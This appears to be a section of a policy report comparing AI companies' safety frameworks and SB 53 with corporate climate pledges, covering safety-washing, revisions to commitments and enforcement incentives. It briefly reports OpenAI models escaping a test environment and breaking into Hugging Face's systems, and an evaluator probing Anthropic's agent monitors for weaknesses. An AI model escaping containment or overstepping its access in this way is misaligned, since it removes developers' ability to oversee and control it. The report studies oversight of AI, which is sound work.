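The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, five months after California's SB 53 took effect. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk plans. The institute took its indicators for risk plans from SaferAI, so its grades are not a fully independent check on the 2025 scores.

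| Company | Stelling and colleagues' score for the plan | Future of Life Institute's grade for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two rankings are similar, but they use different scales, so they can't be compared to tell whether the plans improved. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a D− without having published a plan, partly because the reviewers credited them with dedicated safety teams. xAI, which had published a plan, scored only one step higher.

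Across the six areas combined, Anthropic again came first, with a C+. OpenAI's grade is a C+ in the report's text but a C in its table. The C matches OpenAI's score of 2.28, since a C+ starts at 2.3. Google DeepMind received a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute found that companies published fuller plans as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers. For example, OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and Meta's plan gives its board no power over whether to release a model. The first compulsory climate reports in the EU had a similar weakness.

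Overall grades fell at four of the eight companies also graded in the previous December's edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and rose only at Meta. This is weak evidence of decline, because the editions are about half a year apart and the institute had added questions about harmful incidents and military work, which may account for some of the lower grades.

The institute also discusses the charge of safety-washing when it covers how companies test for risk. It says a narrow definition of dangerous abilities lets companies present their products as safer than their rivals', though the products differ only marginally on the largest risks. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm.

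Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, even though their customers can add the safety controls they need. That is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published the risk plan it had agreed to publish.

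Some developers now have two plans. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with Californian and EU law. OpenAI will keep its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the older plan may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic has had a separate compliance plan since December 2025. Having two plans is reasonable because laws use their own definitions. But a company could also put modest promises in the plan that regulators read and keep more demanding ones in a plan that it can change more freely.

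### Did companies keep their promises?

The largest study of whether AI companies have kept their promises covers an earlier set. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company passed an indicator if it had published enough evidence of compliance by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with colleagues.

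The average company passed 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 and Apple last with four. The companies that signed in July 2023, which included most of the leading developers, averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy to obtain it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the first can be right. No company met more than two of the three security indicators, so even if the other five had all met two, the average would have been

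5 × 66.7% ÷ 16 ≈ 20.8%

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their models. Other scores are too generous. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, largely because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

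The 53% therefore cannot be compared with the 61% of companies that met their 2020 climate targets. Those companies had promised a percentage cut by a given year, whereas a commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams" has no number or deadline. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no record of their conduct before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment soon after making it and say what they changed as a result.

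Less evidence exists on whether companies follow their own risk plans. Stelling and colleagues allege that xAI did not. Its plan had committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and limits. An earlier draft of the plan had set thresholds for dangerous abilities, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of hacking skills. The final plan, published in August, had no such thresholds.

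xAI could answer that its plan was still a draft when it released the model, which would weaken the charge that it broke a commitment. It would not explain why the thresholds disappeared so soon after a model had passed them. When a company moves its climate baseline just before a deadline, assessors at least have the old emissions figures to compare with the new ones.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing was completed only after a period of broad use inside the company. That was too late for risks that can arise before release, such as a model escaping from a test environment. No other developer disclosed when outside testing took place relative to internal use, so OpenAI's rivals may have done the same or worse.

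### Rewriting the plan

AI companies revise their plans much more often than most companies revise their climate targets. Anthropic has published nine versions of its plan since 2023. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of the 12 companies' plans and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions. For every important change, it checked whether a reader would have learned of it from the company's own account of the revision.

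Suppose Fennick used to test its models every three months and now promises to do so every six. Zhu counts the change as fully announced if Fennick says exactly that, partly announced if it says only that it has "updated the testing schedule", and silent if it says nothing. Companies fully announced 36% of changes, partly announced 34% and made 30% silently.

Three-quarters of the changes to the companies' risk plans weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not fully announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Companies similarly dropped many of their 2020 climate targets without reporting a failure.

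These percentages are less certain than they look. A Claude model made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding. Zhu then rechecked 244 of the 710 commitments individually, and no other person coded them independently. Repeated runs of the model agreed closely, but they could share the same mistakes. The rules also count a change as a weakening if it makes a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. Dropping a minor reporting practice counts as much as dropping a promise to halt development.

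Readers could see every change if companies published a marked-up comparison of the old and new versions of their plans. Anthropic has done this for its last five revisions, while xAI has not published any account of what changed in its four. SB 53 requires a large developer to justify a material change within 30 days, but not to list each commitment it has altered. A developer that halved how often it tests could comply by explaining that "the science of testing has moved on" without mentioning the reduction.

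### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause alone

Anthropic made the most disputed revision publicly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. Under version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, Anthropic would instead consider pausing depending on what its competitors were doing.

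The reasoning behind such a condition is that a company that stops alone gives up its lead to less careful rivals, a large sacrifice that may protect nobody. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has since endorsed having the option to slow or pause development. Under both proposals, as the Future of Life Institute describes them, a slowdown or pause would happen only if several large companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had too.

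Marlow Steel makes a similar case when it says it cannot switch to hydrogen until someone builds a pipeline. The dependency is real, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made its promise in 2023. Until its models became dangerous enough for a pause to be a serious possibility, the promise required little of the company and let it present itself as willing to stop.

One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI, and one called Anthropic's plan for limiting the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". The institute recommends that Anthropic reverse its retreat, yet it ranked the company first. Both judgements can be right, because a company can be safer than its competitors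 and still be unsafe.

The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. The earlier promises had been less firm than they sounded. No company had scored above 50% on this point in the SaferAI study, and Anthropic's previous policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

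Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised part of the first report. METR doubted the value of survey answers like those Anthropic had used, and said Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR wrote a separate version of its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, which suggests that the criticism had some effect.

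Anthropic has replaced a promise about what it would do with promises about what it will disclose. In the terms used for climate plans, its policy became more complete but less demanding. Calling this safety-washing would require evidence that the company did not mean its original promise or misdescribed the new ones. An open change of policy is not enough evidence of either.

### When OpenAI did stop

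OpenAI provides the best evidence that safety concerns can still hold up an AI company's work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test of its hacking abilities. OpenAI's plan, as Stelling and colleagues recorded it, commits the company to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds. The August pause met this commitment only partly, at most, because it covered some training and not all development. OpenAI was also rewriting the plan at the time.

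According to eWeek, OpenAI paused the run while it strengthened its safeguards. It also tightened network access, permissions and the isolation of test environments across its research systems.

Pausing a large training run probably delays the models that depend on it, so OpenAI's decision to pause is more convincing than anything it could write in a plan, just as a steelmaker's capital spending is more convincing than its climate plan. But the pause followed an incident that the company's controls had failed to prevent, and it was up to OpenAI when to resume. A company might decide differently if it faced a long delay and a competitor was about to overtake it.

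### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could learn much more about whether a company is following its plan if they could see what happens inside it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first attempts at this. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and found several previously unknown weaknesses that a desk review of Anthropic's plan could not have revealed.

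The second assessment came after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect some of the relevant data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

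The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more outside scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on an ongoing basis, saying they were key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, which would let them examine internal systems, talk to staff and read unpublished documents. Inspectors already work on site in industries such as banking and nuclear power.

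Employee-level access goes well beyond what climate assessors usually get. An auditor checks a steelmaker's emissions figures, but nobody from TPI is present when the board decides whether to reline a furnace. An evaluator inside an AI company could see whether it ran the tests it promised, what the results were and whether anyone overruled them. But the company still chooses whom to invite, and METR lacks the legal powers that bank examiners have.

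The arrangements' usefulness to the public will depend on what the evaluators may say and when. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. They would let a company remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and would have evaluators state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. A company with the right to delay a report could undermine this without redacting anything. If an evaluator found in March that the company had skipped a test, and agreed to wait until June to publish, the company could release the model in April, before the public learned about the skipped test.

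## What the climate record predicts for compulsory AI risk plans

A sceptic who has followed the climate evidence could make a short argument about the new AI laws in California, New York and the EU:

1. Most corporate climate plans fail tests of credibility.
2. They fail because companies write the plans themselves, carrying them out is expensive, results arrive late and are hard to judge, and broken promises cost little.
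3. AI risk plans share these features.
4. AI risk plans will therefore tend to become safety-washing, even where the law requires them.

The evidence supports some of these steps better than others, and correcting the weaker ones changes the forecast.

### Is the climate record really that bad?

A defender of the companies could argue that assessors have made the record look worse than it is. CDP's figure of fewer than 1% excludes any plan with even one missing answer, and 61% of companies with a 2020 target reported meeting it. On this view, companies mostly keep their promises, even though they are careless about disclosure.

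This defence fails for the items that cost money. TPI scores each of those separately, and fewer than 1% of 2,000 large companies had committed to phase out investment in carbon-intensive assets. Many of the 2020 targets were also small. The premise therefore holds only in a narrower form, which is that companies readily publish the cheap parts of a plan and often keep modest promises, but few commit to the expensive parts.

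### Did the sceptic find the right causes?

Steelmakers and carmakers both write their own plans and face the same weak penalties, but carmakers have cut their emissions intensity much faster because electric cars are already commercially viable. Weak plans may mostly reflect missing technology. If so, a stricter reporting rule would do little for a steelmaker that cannot buy hydrogen.

The sceptic already lists cost as a cause, so this objection supports part of the premise. Evidence on the other causes comes from governments that changed the rules while the technology stayed much the same. After UK companies and US industrial facilities had to publish their direct emissions, those emissions fell by about 8% relative to comparable companies or sites elsewhere. Under a French law with small fines and little guidance, almost half the companies studied filed nothing.

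The best evidence concerns results that are hard to judge. Publishing comparable figures seems to have changed behaviour without heavy penalties, so a reporting law with a low fine can still work if it produces figures that outsiders can use.

### Do AI risk plans share these causes?

Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards under SB 53, and Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) criticises the law for requiring companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that they work. A developer would break the law by releasing a model that fails its own tests if its framework rules out such a release, so the paper's other criticism, that SB 53 doesn't forbid these releases, is only partly right.

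Results are hard to judge too, because few AI plans contain numerical risk thresholds and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, no standardised external audits exist. The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that a company's safeguards are good. If good safeguards left a 1% chance of disaster each year and poor ones left a 2% chance, the chance of getting through ten years without a disaster would be 90% with good safeguards and 82% with poor ones.

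Companies also seem to prefer talking about some risks over others. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some precautions, but they rarely said which risk each precaution addressed. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed, and contains only 15 developers of general-purpose AI, so a couple of companies could change the percentages for that group considerably.

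The comparison is weakest on legal force, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. Marlow Steel can cancel its hydrogen furnace without breaking a law on transition plans, but Fennick, an invented AI developer, would break SB 53 if it skipped a test that its framework required. However, Fennick can rewrite the framework first, so the law binds it to a promise only while the promise stays in the framework.

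### A weak plan can be honest

AI risk plans could turn out as weak as climate plans without being safety-washing. Suppose Fennick writes that it will test its models "when we judge it useful". This promises almost nothing, but it won't mislead a careful reader. Fennick would be safety-washing if its chief executive then told customers that its testing was the most rigorous in the industry.

Companies announced their climate targets prominently, then reported missing them quietly or not at all. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* (2026) describes a similar bias in how companies discuss AI. Ilan Strauss and colleagues examined more than 7,800 corporate filings and found that about two-thirds of AI disclosures emphasised benefits without including significant risks. Most companies that file such reports do not build frontier models, so this is stronger evidence about corporate habits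 than about AI risk plans.

The climate record suggests that companies are more likely to publish thin AI risk plans and flattering publicity than outright lies. SB 53 treats these problems very differently.

### What SB 53 forbids companies to say

According to the text in the AGORA database, SB 53 bans every developer of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. The ban on misleading claims about following a framework applies only to large developers. The law exempts a statement only if it was both reasonable and made in good faith, so sincere belief is not enough, much as in the Australian test that the court applied to Santos.

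If Fennick announced that it ran all six tests in its framework when it ran only five, investigators could compare the announcement with its records. If it said instead that its safeguards were "appropriate", they would have to argue about what the word means. The ban is therefore easiest to enforce when a plan is specific, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. But it covers more statements than the law used against TotalEnergies, which is limited to those connected with a sale. A false claim in an interview or a letter to investors could count.

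*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the ban encourages companies to avoid discussing catastrophic risk. The law still requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, before or when it releases a new frontier model. The developer may remove sensitive details, but it generally has to explain what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the original for five years. Companies are more likely to stop discussing catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, where they currently volunteer information.

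The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut it from $10 million and added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, and only from large developers. A smaller developer that lied about its model's dangers would break the ban but face no fine under this law.

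### When does overstating pay?

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds’ 600% stock surge says a lot*, compares greenwashing with "AI washing", by which he means overselling the benefits of AI while glossing over its risks. He argues that it persists because companies expect to gain more from it than they expect to lose in penalties. For a company that cares only about money, overstating its safety work pays when:

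chance of detection × penalty < cost saved

Suppose Fennick has promised a safety test that would delay a release by four weeks and cost it $40 million in sales. It skips the test and claims to have run it. The $1 million maximum fine is real, but the other numbers are illustrative. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected fine for one violation is $250,000. Even if Fennick were certain to be caught, it would pay $1 million to save $40 million. A delay of about 17 hours would cost it as much as the maximum fine.

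The Attorney General might count several violations, since skipping the test and lying about it are separate breaches. Ten violations would still cost at most $10 million, a quarter of what Fennick saved.

A fine is only part of what a company could lose.

| Cost to Fennick if someone finds out | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|
| Maximum fine for one violation | $1 million |
| Business from customers who leave | $100 million |
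| Settlement with shareholders | $80 million |
| Total | $181 million |

With a 25% chance of detection, Fennick's expected loss is now about $45 million, so skipping the test no longer pays. At 20%, the expected loss is about $36 million, and it does. The break-even point is about 22%, and abolishing the fine would barely change it. In this example, Fennick's decision depends almost entirely on whether people find out and whether customers and courts respond.

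The climate record gives little reason to rely on customers or investors to punish broken commitments, since researchers found no measurable penalty for the 88 companies that missed their 2020 targets. Missing a target is different from lying about it, though, and Dhanorkar points to Volkswagen, which lost more than $30 billion in fines, settlements and criminal charges after US regulators found that it had cheated on emissions tests. Those regulators had a legal limit and a way to measure exhaust gases. The Attorney General has no such limit or measurement for most AI risks, but could establish whether Fennick ran a particular test.

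Lawsuits could put more pressure on companies than the fine does. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) discusses a case against General Motors and its driverless car company, Cruise. A Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, but Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Investors sued. The court compared Cruise's public statements with what the company had to tell regulators, and in March 2025 it allowed key claims to proceed. AI laws will create many more records that can be compared with companies' public statements. SB 53 doesn't let injured people sue under the act itself, as Stanford Law School points out, but it leaves companies' duties under other laws in place.

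Employees may make detection more likely. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and at least some of them would presumably know that Fennick had skipped a test.

But Fennick has an easier option than lying. It could change "before every release" to "where appropriate", publish the new wording with a justification, and lawfully skip the test. This would save the same $40 million and risk little more than criticism. Heavier penalties for false statements would make this option more attractive, unless customers, assessors or lawmakers also pressed the company on what its plan contains.

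The calculation also leaves out managers' own concern about the danger, so it would not easily have predicted OpenAI's decision to pause a large training run in August 2026.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can also act against companies for unfair or deceptive business practices. It began a probe of AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

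OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October, in the latest known step, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, and they do not establish that either company misled anyone.

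Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes in how it designs its models, which could matter far more to it than a $1 million fine. Separately, a group of state attorneys general has sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

The inquiry probably makes false safety claims riskier, especially in advertising, but it may do less about claims in a technical framework that few consumers read. Its effect also depends on whether companies see it as fair. Curi observed that the government's focus on Anthropic seemed to confirm the company's warning that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. If companies believe officials choose targets for political reasons, they may worry more about offending officials than about being accurate.

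### What scholars have learned from climate reporting

Saeri and colleagues are fairly hopeful about compulsory reporting. Companies first reported climate risks inconsistently, researchers measured the gaps, a common framework followed, and governments eventually made reporting compulsory. Saeri and colleagues cite the 8% fall in UK emissions as evidence that compulsory reporting changed behaviour, and argue that AI reporting is still near the beginning of this sequence. When 24 organisations completed the first reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international scheme, reviewers found the answers too general and hard to compare or verify.

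Saeri and colleagues propose that every large company report on a few common AI risks, with further requirements depending on its industry and its role in AI. Companies would also link each precaution to the risk it addresses. This would make reports easier to check, but most of the content would still be prose, so the success of the UK rule is only indirect evidence for the proposal. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge research showing that companies may disclose strategically instead of changing what they do.

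Dhanorkar also wants common standards, along with outside verification and penalties large enough to matter. He warns that corporate sustainability took more than 25 years to move from a first framework to compulsory standards, and that political support for it has since weakened. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* adds that overlapping climate initiatives confused investors, and that frameworks contributed to a backlash by drifting into wider political questions. AI developers could repeat the overlap, since some already publish separate plans for different purposes.

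Stanford Law School is much more doubtful about disclosure, pointing out that financial reporting did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. These examples show that disclosure can fail to solve a large problem, but it could still help a little, just as an 8% cut in emissions would help without solving climate change.

A more radical lesson is that governments should limit the danger directly. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) compares voluntary AI commitments with climate policy before the EU capped industrial emissions in 2005. Emissions covered by the cap have since fallen by roughly 47%, though some of the decline would presumably have happened anyway as renewable energy became cheaper. AI risk can't be measured in tonnes, so the nearest equivalent to a cap would be a ban on releasing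 models that fail a required test. Stanford Law School says that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, contained such a ban. Lawmakers would still have to decide which tests were good enough.

### Where the comparison is weakest

AI risk has no agreed unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, so outsiders cannot easily compare companies, which makes safety-washing more likely. The small number of companies makes it less likely, because journalists and researchers can read every plan and revision, although developers can also excuse themselves by pointing to their few close rivals. Climate targets fall due on a fixed date, whereas AI commitments, including the conditions for halting deployment that METR found in companies' plans, usually take effect when a model reaches a certain capability. A developer that runs its own tests has some control over when it declares that a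 model has reached that capability, which makes it easier to loosen or avoid a commitment. However, a model may reach it within months, while the managers who made the promise are still in charge and cannot leave the failure to a successor. Assessors working inside the companies most clearly make safety-washing less likely, provided that they can publish what they find.

### Five predictions that could prove wrong

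The climate record supports predictions specific enough for researchers to check at the end of 2028. A general forecast of "safety-washing" would be too broad to test, since a determined critic could find an example in almost any year. The numerical cut-offs in the predictions are judgements, not estimates from the climate data.

| Prediction | Sign to look for | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
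| Nearly all covered developers publish plans, but leave out costly commitments | At least 90% publish, but fewer than 25% state how much risk they will accept in numbers | Most plans contain numerical limits and firm rules for stopping a release |
| Companies loosen commitments before they bind | Weaker wording appears shortly before a model reaches the relevant threshold | Most companies keep the wording and apply the promised safeguards |
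| Breaking a commitment costs little | After proven breaches, fines and lost business are smaller than what the company saved | Breaches usually lead to losses larger than the savings |
| Enforcement makes companies more cautious in what they write | After the first penalties, new plans contain fewer numbers, dates and firm promises | New plans contain more of these, with supporting evidence |
| Conduct improves where reports are numerical, comparable and checked | Published results improve and the gaps between companies narrow | Results stay the same, or improve only because companies change how they count |

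Nearly every company required to publish a plan will probably do so, because a plan is easy to produce and a regulator can immediately see that one is missing. California covers only a few prominent companies, so widespread failure to file, as happened in France, is unlikely there. Numerical limits will probably be less common, because they could stop a company from releasing a profitable model, and few of the plans that Stelling and colleagues graded contained one.

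Companies are likely to loosen their commitments, because a commitment restricts them little until a model approaches the threshold. Most of the important changes that Zhu traced went in that direction, but testing this explanation properly requires knowing when each change was made. If Fennick weakens a commitment two years before any model comes near the threshold, it may have learned something about testing, but that is much harder to believe if the change comes a week after a worrying test result.

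Breaches should cost companies little because the maximum fine is low and customers may find that the other leading developers are no better. With so few companies, researchers will mostly have to study individual cases. Anthropic was pitching investors on a stock market listing in October 2026, and a listing would let researchers see how its share price responds to a breach. Any response would need careful interpretation, because investors might welcome the news that a company had avoided an expensive delay by breaching its plan, just as share prices tended to fall when companies announced emissions targets.

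Lawyers already give advice that would lead to cautious wording. Pao and colleagues recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a legal or industry definition. In the Cruise case, investors could sue over the claim that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, which has a technical definition, but not over the claim that they were "fully driverless". The lawyers also recommend documenting the factual basis for every claim before making it, which could make statements more accurate as well as vaguer.

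Some of this caution may be unnecessary. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, argues in *Corporate transition plans and legal liability* that giving too much weight to fears of liability could lead to inadequate climate disclosure. Regulators could explain what evidence would make a specific AI safety claim reasonable, and so avoid the uncertainty that Canada's greenwashing law created.

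The prediction that compulsory AI risk plans will bring real improvement depends on finding figures that can be used as tonnes of emissions are used in climate plans. Developers could report the share of promised tests they completed before release, or the number of days between a model's first use inside the company and its first outside test. An independent assessor could check both. These figures would not measure the chance of a catastrophe. A company could also improve its completion rate by promising fewer tests, so assessors would need to publish the number and difficulty of the tests as well.

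Current laws provide only part of this. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days of discovering them, and from 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours. But California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law, and the annual summaries that begin in 2027 will contain only anonymised, combined information. Officials will therefore be able to compare developers in ways that the public and rival companies cannot. This could matter a lot, because US factories significantly cut their emissions only once the figures were public.
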